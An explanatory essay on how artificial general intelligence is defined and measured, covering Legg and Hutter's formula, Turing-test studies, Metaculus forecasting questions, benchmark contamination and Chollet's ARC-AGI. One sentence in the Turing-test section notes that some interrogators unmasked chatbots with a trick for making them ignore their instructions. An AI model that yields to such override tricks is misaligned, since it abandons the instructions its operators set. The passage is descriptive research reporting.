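# Defining artificial general intelligence: concrete tests or general cognitive criteria

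## What does a definition of AGI have to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad rather than narrow intelligence, usually compared with a human's. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow because it could only play chess. Kasparov could also hold a conversation or learn a new language, and researchers use the term AGI for a machine with a similar range of abilities.

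Nobody has settled how wide the range must be, or how well the machine must do across it. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that machines met some of the older definitions several years ago but still fall short of others. That month, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that they named no definition, test or threshold.

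### Where the term came from

Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. He feared that factories able to run and copy themselves would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to stop. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". People would be able to use them in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that needed a human mind. He cared whether a machine could replace human brains in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, not whether it was conscious.

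Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the history from there. (They quote Gubrud's sentence without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look milder than it was.) In 2001 Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, came up with the same term without having seen Gubrud's paper, and suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. It uses "AGI" to mean systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". The people who took up the term in those years were outsiders. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines got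 a reputation as "a nutcase".

The emphasis shifted toward economic value. OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", one of many rival definitions quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024). The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar "employment test" in 2005, which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

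Whether a machine counts as AGI can depend on which of these wordings is used. A machine with the mind of a bright ten-year-old would understand itself fairly well and regularly learn to solve new kinds of problems, so it would arguably qualify under Goertzel and Pennachin's wording. But it would be very bad at most paid work, so it would not meet OpenAI's. A collection of programs, each trained for one occupation and unable to learn another, might together outperform humans at most paid work, and OpenAI's plural "systems" would seem to include them. OpenAI also left open whether "most" refers to hours, occupations or wages. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that measuring intelligence by economic value means treating other work as less important.

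A definition of AGI has to specify both how broad a system's abilities are and how good it is at them. Part of the confusion about AGI comes from treating these as one question. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but, on one view that Musser reports, already general. Goertzel himself regards the human level as "an arbitrary point".

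### Intelligence as a formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without reference to the human level. They gathered psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed what these had in common into one sentence, which they then expressed mathematically: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

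An agent, in their sense, is anything that receives signals and responds with actions. An environment is whatever it deals with. The two take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that seemingly any game, puzzle or test fits this mould. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

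$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each next action in the light of everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is one environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1;
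- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1;
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total, which halves with every extra bit;
- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

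An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about a millionth, so simple environments dominate the sum. Deep Blue scores very low because chess takes a long program to describe and Deep Blue collects little reward anywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward scores higher because it can exploit some regularity in almost every environment. This ranking is right if the goal is to measure generality.

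The weights rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter defend it with the example of a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Everyone marks 10 as correct, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They argue that preferring the simple rule is part of what people mean by intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. The weights also depend on which reference computer people choose. Switching to another one changes each $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about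 a thousand.

No one can calculate the score, because it depends on $K$. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, one would have to run every shorter candidate and check its output, but no general method can tell a program that will run forever from one that is about to finish. So there may always be a shorter description that nobody has found yet. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a procedure can approach the true value but cannot determine how close it is. Any real test has to use a finite sample of environments.

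The formula is also incomplete as a definition of AGI because it gives a scale without specifying the score at which a machine becomes generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how a human would score. Much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, so they wonder whether people would score very well compared with some learning algorithms.

### What a driving test can teach

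A driving test illustrates the difference between a property and a test for it. The property the test should measure, the ability to drive safely, is the *construct*. It includes driving in rain, on motorways and with tired children in the back seat, most of which the learner will not face during the test. The test supplies an *operational definition*, which states the procedure and result that count as being able to drive safely. For example, the learner might have to drive for forty minutes with an examiner and make no more than a certain number of faults.

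*Reliability* is the consistency of a test's results. A driving test is unreliable if the same learner would pass with one examiner on Monday and fail with another on Tuesday. Legg and Hutter want an intelligence test to give about the same score each time, and they worry about bias from the person who administers it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the result reflects the construct and not something else. Suppose the local test centre uses six routes and a learner has rehearsed them all. Her pass may show mainly that she knows those routes, so examiners could consistently pass her and still be wrong about how well she drives elsewhere. A sensible check is whether the result agrees with other evidence and predicts anything, such as drivers' later accidents.

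In logic, a condition is *necessary* if nothing counts without meeting it, and *sufficient* if everything that meets it counts. Passing the driving test is not sufficient for being able to drive, as the learner with the six routes shows. It isn't necessary either, because a farmer who has driven on her own land for thirty years can drive even if she has never taken the test. But the law can stipulate that passing is both necessary and sufficient for holding a *licence*. Much confusion about AGI comes from confusing having an ability with meeting an official standard for it. A company or a forecaster can stipulate that a machine counts as AGI once it passes test X, and within their arrangement it does, but that doesn't settle whether the machine has general intelligence.

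One could try to avoid this problem by dropping the construct and keeping only the test. The psychologist Edwin Boring did this in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. Legg and Hutter find the remark less facetious than it sounds, since intelligence is an abstract ability that shows itself in many tasks. But it makes the definition circular, a long-standing complaint that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take up. If only intelligence tests can confirm what intelligence tests measure, no result could show that a test measures the wrong thing.

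### Who needs a definition, and how exact it must be

Forecasters need the most precision. A bet on AGI by 2030 is worth making only if two people who disagree about everything else would agree on the closing date who had won. Putting a number in the definition doesn't guarantee this. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how far off AGI was, meaning a system that could start, grow and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. According to NDTV's *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'*, Huang replied that it was already here. He was thinking of something like an app that many people use for a couple of months before it dies away, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Two people betting on Fridman's definition could still disagree about the result, because he didn't say how long the company must last, or whether a machine must have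 built one or only be able to.

A contract needs an outcome that both parties will accept when a great deal of money depends on it. Its wording can be looser than a bet's if it names a judge. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until a panel of experts verified AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raised the question of how the panel would decide. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms, which Willison (2026) compared with their earlier statements. The revenue share now runs through 2030 and Microsoft's licence through 2032. The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone. Fixed dates, which don't need a panel of experts to verify them, had replaced it.

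Researchers benefit from a definition of AGI that lets them rank systems and, preferably, see where the weaker ones fall short. Legg and Veness complained in 2011 that without a more precise definition of intelligence, the field would lack reliable ways to measure progress. A scale for comparing systems would answer that complaint even if the threshold for AGI stayed vague, so researchers can do without an exact threshold. Burnell and colleagues accordingly propose to report a system's strengths and weaknesses ability by ability, compared with a sample of human adults.

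Policy falls in between, and how precise the definition must be depends on the policy. According to NDTV, a United Nations council of former General Assembly presidents released a report in 2025 calling for global coordination on the dangers of AGI. A rough definition is enough for a call like that. A law that obliges a company to stop or pay once it has built AGI would need wording as precise as a contract's, because the company's lawyers will read it as closely as they would a contract. Regulators also have to act early, so a warning sign that is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI may serve them better than a perfect definition they can apply only once AGI has been built. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that calling something intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval of it, so the choice of what counts is political. That hardly matters for a private bet, but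 it matters a good deal when the definition binds people who had no part in choosing it.

### A test anyone can check, or a criterion someone must judge

Named tests suit the uses that need the most precision, because if the definition consists of a task, a procedure and a pass mark, anyone can look up whether a machine has passed. But a machine may pass without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with random numbers. A sequence is random, roughly, if it has no regularity at all. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a batch of tests. If they instead *defined* a random sequence as one that passes the batch, a sequence with a regular pattern designed to pass every test would count as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as cleanly as possible and keep improving the tests.

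That is good advice for a scientist, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide by a deadline whether a payment is due. A general criterion identifies the right thing but leaves people to judge whether a system meets it, and people with different interests will judge differently.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has offered both a general definition of AGI and a concrete test for it. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* reports his long-standing definition, a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive abilities humans can", and his test, which is to train a system on nothing later than 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is far easier to picture, but hardly any human could pass it, so passing can't be necessary for having human abilities. A machine that did pass might still be unable to comfort a friend or plan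 a week's meals. The definition avoids these problems, but it includes no list of the abilities, no way to measure them, and no indication of which humans Hassabis means. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have listed ten abilities, but each of them still needs its own tests.

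## What is gained and lost when AGI is defined by a list of tests?

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known early proposal for judging machines by a named test. He set aside the question of whether machines can think and described a game that a machine might win.

### The imitation game

In the Turing test, a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. Both try to come across as the human, and the machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which. Turing meant the test to be broad, so interrogators can bring up almost any subject. Some critics have called it too easy because human judges are fallible, and others have called it too hard because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest.

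Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 284 psychology students and online workers. Each interrogator messaged a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, and the median game had eight messages. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

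The interrogators also did little to test intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed the witnesses' knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators wrote something bizarre to see what would happen, or tried a standard trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions, but few people thought of doing either.

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) later gave 557 pairs of these conversations to software judges in *Inverse Turing Bench*. The original interrogators had correctly identified the human in 55% of the pairs, and in only 40% of those where the machine was playing a character. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, identified the human in 89% of all pairs, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78%. Part of their advantage may come from training on GPT-4.5's prose, since the best judges were released after that model. But the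 transcripts evidently contained clues that people had missed. The same machine could therefore pass with one panel of judges and fail with another.

### Coffee, a degree and a job

Later proposals tested machines on tasks outside a chat window. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a robot should walk into an unfamiliar American home and make a cup of coffee with whatever machine it finds there. Ben Goertzel proposed that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes as human students do, and earn a degree. AGI Society lists both, along with Nilsson's employment test, among the proposals reviewed in a 2020 survey. It finds that researchers still have no generally accepted test for AGI.

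The coffee test requires a good deal of common sense about kitchens. A robot has to recognise an unfamiliar coffee maker, guess which cupboard the filters are in, and notice that the jug is already full. Anyone with a robot and access to other people's homes could run the test. But Wozniak's short description doesn't specify how many homes the robot must visit or how long it may take. A company could also train a robot for kitchens alone, and that robot would be about as narrow as Deep Blue.

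A degree covers more material and takes years, so completing one should show that a student can learn, provided the student started without knowing the material. A language model already trained on the textbooks could write the essays and sit the exams without learning anything from the course.

Nilsson tried to rule out narrow machines by asking for "educable" systems that people could teach to do different jobs, instead of a special-purpose program for each job. His test measures the share of jobs that machines can do, so a bet on AGI would still require choosing what share counts.

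### Four clauses for "weakly general AI"

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast the answers to precisely worded questions, needed an AGI question it could resolve on a particular day. One of its two main AGI questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. To count, "a single unified software system" must meet four criteria that a typical college-educated human should be able to meet easily.

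The first clause is a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, and its silver medal was for a program that fooled half the judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 final, which had four rounds. In each round, four judges each questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. Mitsuku won the bronze medal that year but fell far short of silver.

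Even a perfect imitator could fail under these rules. If the judges can only guess, each has a one-half chance of mistaking the program for the person, so the chance that at least two of the four do is 11/16, or about 69%. The system must also pass "reliably", but the clause gives no required pass rate.

The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest, so nobody awards the medal any more. Metaculus resolved the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as "Ambiguous" within about a month of opening it. People can still hold a test of the same type, but they have to agree on what the type is. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests had asked the chatbots difficult questions about language. For the first contest, however, the organisers recruited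 members of the public through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science, according to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Jones and Bergen's interrogators resemble that first panel, although they had much less time than the judges of 2018.

The second clause requires a score of 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "the vase didn't fit in the box because it was too tall", "it" means the vase. If "tall" becomes "small", "it" means the box. Grammar doesn't determine which meaning is right, so the schemas were meant to show that a machine knows how vases and boxes behave. The questions are public, so anyone can still run this test, but a model may have seen the answers.

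The third clause requires a score in the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In 2016 this meant a score of 600. The machine has to work from images of the pages, so it must read diagrams and layout as well as reason. It must also have had fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data, so that it can't succeed through familiarity with the exam. That limit may have been practical in 2020, but developers now train models on text from much of the web, where practice papers are common. They rarely publish a full list of what they used, so an outsider who can mark the exam still can't check whether the machine met the limit.

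The last clause is about *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player steers an explorer through underground rooms. The machine has to learn the game from the screen and visit all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The game is notorious among researchers because a player scores nothing until after a long series of correct moves, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no feedback. This was a sensible test of efficient learning in 2020, but it is less clear what "learn" would mean for a language model that has read a guide to the game.

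In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that machines had met every clause except the Atari game. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Metaculus has not confirmed any of this, and each part depends on a generous reading. GPT-3's published scores were just under 90% on the original schemas and about 78% on Winogrande, the harder set given as an example in the clause. Mollick also names three models, while the question requires one system to do everything. A recent model could probably match all three, but somebody would have to test it.

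"Unified" means that the system must be able to, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. But models now usually run inside a harness, the software that handles their memory and tools, and the definition leaves open how much of the harness can be specialised for Atari.

### A model Ferrari and a two-hour conversation

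The second main question, Matthew Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) on Metaculus, sets a higher standard. Its Turing test lasts two hours and is explicitly adversarial, so the judges must ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. Participants can send pictures and audio as well as text. Jones and Bergen's five-minute result is favorable to the machines but far from enough to meet this requirement. In two hours, a judge can return to an earlier answer, or teach the witness a card game and see whether it can play.

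The machine also has to control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, from human-readable instructions. This test was meant to show that the machine's understanding extends to physical objects. Anyone with a suitable robot and a kit could run it, but a paralysed person would fail it unaided.

The other two clauses are written tests. On a question-answering set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, covering 57 subjects from law to medicine, the machine must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. On APPS, a set of programming problems, its first attempt must be entirely correct for 90% of the problems at job-interview level. The question set was meant to show breadth of knowledge, and APPS the ability to turn a description into a working program. Leading models have averaged around 90% on the question set since about 2024, but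 that doesn't show that they score at least 75% in every subject. People can still run both tests, but developers have less and less reason to publish the results. The scores that AGI Society quotes for OpenAI's newest model come from newer, harder tests instead.

Few people would get 90% across 57 subjects. The copy of the criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, says only that "at least some humans" could complete them. Matuschak, a software researcher, writes in his notes that the criteria look to him more like a weak superintelligence than AGI. Traders in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the criteria being too weak. They worry that a rigid system, unable to acquire really new abilities, could still meet every clause.

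### Fewer clauses, or more forgiving ones

Barnett later decided his list was out of date. In July 2022 he replaced it with a single requirement, in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means the judges and human witnesses all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges and witnesses all do their best to make the machine lose. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses.

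That pass mark is more lenient than it sounds. With five human witnesses, a judge counts in the machine's favour if he or she finds at least one of them less convincing than the machine. Suppose a machine is indistinguishable from a person, and so deserves to pass. If the judges rank all six at random, each has only a one-in-six chance of putting the machine last. With four judges, its chance of passing is about 98%, compared with 69% for the Loebner silver medal, even though Barnett made the questioning harsher.

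The new test also stays useful longer than an exam, because an expert judge can study this year's failures and ask about them, whereas an SAT paper stays the same after every model has been trained on it. But the test measures how well an AI hides that it is a machine as well as how able it is. Steve Worswick, who built Mitsuku, pointed out that someone who instantly gave the exact population of Norway wouldn't seem very human, so a chatbot in a Turing test does better to say that it has no idea. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, adopted a similar definition but conceded that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become enormously valuable. Hager and colleagues' results make this worry more concrete. If judges learn to spot the statistical patterns that GPTZero detects, the test will get harder for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

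Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed a longer list. Their ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Others are writing a book that could win a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay that could win an Oscar, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. AGI Society reports that they treat success at eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, which is a weaker claim than that eight successes constitute AGI.

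Allowing two failures makes a large difference. A machine with an independent 80% chance at each task has an 11% chance of succeeding at all ten, but a 68% chance of succeeding at eight or more. One badly chosen task therefore can't make a machine fail the whole test. But there are only seven tasks besides the book, the screenplay and the discovery, so a machine must still succeed at one of those three, which almost no human ever does. Someone also has to decide what "could win a Pulitzer" means, and people will find it much harder to agree on whether a novel is great than on whether a program is free of bugs.

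### What strangers can agree on

About 1,900 people have forecast when Barnett's first question will be resolved, without having to agree on a theory of intelligence. Looser wording deters some people. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* referred to the Metaculus question but was to be decided by whether industry experts agreed, and one person refused to bet because he thought those experts were biased.

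Metaculus also relies on judgement. Under the original rules, a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers is enough to resolve the weaker question. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. This panel is similar to the one that was supposed to verify AGI for OpenAI and Microsoft. The question's clauses make the panel's job easier because its members have to settle details such as the 24 rooms in a game, rather than the nature of mind.

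OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* summarises five principles that the computer scientist Stuart Shieber proposed for prizes of this sort. One is that judges should apply the spirit of the rules, not the letter. This is sensible for a prize committee but hard to do on a forecasting site, where people's track records already depend on the exact wording. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed with 791 forecasters and a community estimate of 60%, and then awaited resolution.

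A list that requires every clause to be met is also satisfied only when the last one is. If the four clauses of the weaker question are first met in years $T_1$ to $T_4$, the question resolves in $\max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4)$, even if the last clause has little to do with general intelligence. People disagree about which clause will be last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argued that it would be the Turing test, because that is the only clause in which someone actively tries to make the machine fail. A trader in the Manifold market bet against weak AGI by 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the word "unified".

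### Why the forecasts moved

A *median* forecast is the date by which forecasters collectively give an event even odds of happening. For the weaker question, the median was about 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The more recent medians are below. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, recorded the March 2026 value.

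| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
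| Autumn 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the weaker question's median moved sixteen months later, to August 2028, even though models improved a great deal in that time. Simple arithmetic could explain this. In August 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve by 9 January 2026. It didn't, so that probability had to move to later dates. If forecasters changed none of their other views, the new median would be the date by which they had previously given a 62.5% chance of resolution. That date lies somewhere between April 2027 and June 2030, and August 2028 is well within that range. The clauses still matter, because a question can stay open either because machines can't meet a clause or because nobody has run the test.

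The fall in autumn 2026 looks more like a response to capability. Both medians moved earlier, by about one year and two years, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two readings. The timing suggests a link, but few forecasters recorded their reasons. One exception is a trader in Manifold's *AGI When?*, who bought "Yes" after reading Jones and Bergen's result while acknowledging that five minutes is not two hours. The list of "key factors" on the weaker question explains little. In October 2025 its most popular entry, with 27 votes, was a war between China and Taiwan, and another, with 22, was about an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

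Comparing forecasts made on a single date shows the effect of wording more clearly, because the machines are the same for every question. In October 2025 the median forecast was October 2027 for weakly general AI, May 2029 for Barnett's long Turing test, and June 2033 for his original list. Forecasts can differ even between two Turing tests. Forecasters gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the test in Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor's bet by the end of 2029, according to Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Their forecasts for the long, informed test imply a 50% to 75% chance by the same date.

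Most of the four-year gap between Barnett's two questions is probably the time that forecasters expected a robot to need before it could build a model Ferrari. Both questions include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, and the later version's judges are more expert, so that test should be at least as hard to hold and pass. The original question adds the Ferrari and two written tests, but by 2025 few people expected written tests to delay a language model by four years. Some of the gap may also come from who answered, since only 175 people had forecast the later question, compared with about 1,800 for the original.

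## Why does a high benchmark score not settle the question?

The written tests on the Metaculus lists are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score shows that a system did well on those tasks using a particular harness. The system may still do badly on other tasks that require the same ability.

### How a score can mislead

Test items can leak into the training data, and a system can then reproduce answers instead of working them out. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a deliberate, extreme case. The foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests for machines, published a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games in the latest version by replaying moves that people made earlier.

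Accidental leaks are harder to spot. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an older version of ARC-AGI, it gave the model grids of bare digits. In its working, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours the test uses for those digits, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. Even a model choosing from the right ten colours would have only a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits by luck. Gemini 3's training data therefore evidently included ARC puzzles. This doesn't show that the data included the hidden ones, and nobody knows how many points the exposure added to its score.

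A developer can also train for a test without seeing its items. Nvidia's NVARC team did this openly in a 2025 competition, generating practice puzzles and training a small model on them. It won with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. A model trained this way may be good at very little except ARC puzzles.

Outsiders can usually only suspect this of a commercial model. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic, unlike the makers of earlier models, developed it after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning runs, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This pattern fits training on puzzle-like data, but one game is weak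 evidence, and the ARC Prize Foundation attributes the ARC-AGI-3 score to better reasoning.

Some benchmark questions contain errors. Barnett's older Metaculus list uses MMLU, a question set covering 57 subjects. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 5,700 of its questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of the whole set contain an error, such as a wrong answer key or a question with two right answers. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. Barnett's list requires at least 75% in every subject, so a machine could fail despite knowing virology, or pass by having memorised the faulty answer key.

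A benchmark can also cover less than people claim. All three versions of ARC-AGI test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first, 90.4% on the second and 30.2% on the third. Anyone who judged its ability to handle unfamiliar problems from the first score would have expected it to do far better on the third.

Finally, a high score can depend partly on the harness, the software built around the model. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 that let a model run code to search its own history of moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The 97.1% therefore partly reflects how well the harness happened to suit that game.

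### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, thinks even a clean score measures the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a score measures skill at a task, whereas intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Developers can produce a high level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Deep Blue played superb chess because its programmers had supplied most of what it needed, and none of that would have helped it learn draughts.

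His measure compares the skill a system reaches with what it had to go on. The full formula also weights tasks by their importance and averages over the different courses of training a system might receive. Without those refinements it is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{average}} \left[ \theta_T \cdot \frac{GD_T}{P_T + E_T} \right]$$

where

- the *scope* is the range of tasks $T$ over which someone wants to measure intelligence;
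- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that the system reaches on the task;
- $P_T$ stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the system has before it starts learning;
- $E_T$ stands for *experience*, the relevant information it receives while learning, measured against the size of the solution (a lesson it fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again, so $E_T$ can exceed 1);
- $GD_T$ is the *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the solution that the simplest explanation of the training examples leaves out.

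Suppose systems A and B both learn a new card game and both win 80% of their test games. Both already know what cards and suits are, so $P$ is 0.1 for each. The practice rounds explain half of what the test games demand, so $GD$ is 0.5. Suppose also that a hundred rounds of practice carry as much relevant information as the complete solution. A needs 40 rounds and B needs 390. Then

$$I_A = 0.8 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 0.4} = 0.8 \qquad I_B = 0.8 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1 + 3.9} = 0.1$$

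Both systems would score 80% on a benchmark, but A scores eight times higher than B on Chollet's measure and is more likely to do well at the next unfamiliar game. If B's practice had included everything it needed for the test games, its benchmark score would be contaminated. Its generalisation difficulty would then be zero, and so would its score on Chollet's measure, however often it won.

Chollet considers only the sort of tasks people can learn, while Legg and Hutter add up performance across every computable environment. But his measure, like theirs, can't be calculated exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program for a solution. Language models add a practical difficulty. The web text they train on belongs in the denominator of Chollet's measure whether it counts as priors or experience, but no outsider knows how much of it bears on a given task.

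An employer might reply that it doesn't matter how B learned the game if B now plays as well as A. That is reasonable under the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which concerns only performance at paid work, but less so for anyone who wants to know how a machine will handle a job that didn't exist when its developers trained it. The disagreement is over whether "general" means already having many skills or being able to learn new ones.

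### Coloured grids

Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to put this idea into practice. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. A hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The tasks rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that shapes have an inside. People and machines therefore need roughly the same priors, and the small number of examples limits their experience of each task.

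A task counts as solved only if every cell is right, and the score is the share of tasks solved. People take about 30 seconds per task on average, but *H-ARC* (LeGris et al., 2024) found that the average participant solved 64% of the harder public tasks.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Bigger language models did little to raise scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a team called MindsAI reached 55.5% in the 2024 competition. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76%. By July 2026, Opus 5 had scored close to the maximum.

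ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids and scoring of its predecessor but requires longer chains of reasoning. A task may apply several rules in sequence, or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to work out. Blind search, which dominated the early contests, is less effective here because the number of combinations grows with every step. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every task was solvable. People need about 300 seconds per task, ten times as long as before. NVARC won the 2025 competition, which restricted computing power, with a score of 24%, and Opus 5 scored 90.4% the following summer.

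The foundation believes that developers had by then, deliberately or not, trained their models on material very close to both tests. A model can generate grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, millions of times. Eventually, few hidden puzzles differ much from those it has trained on. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't help much if the format makes near-copies easy to produce.

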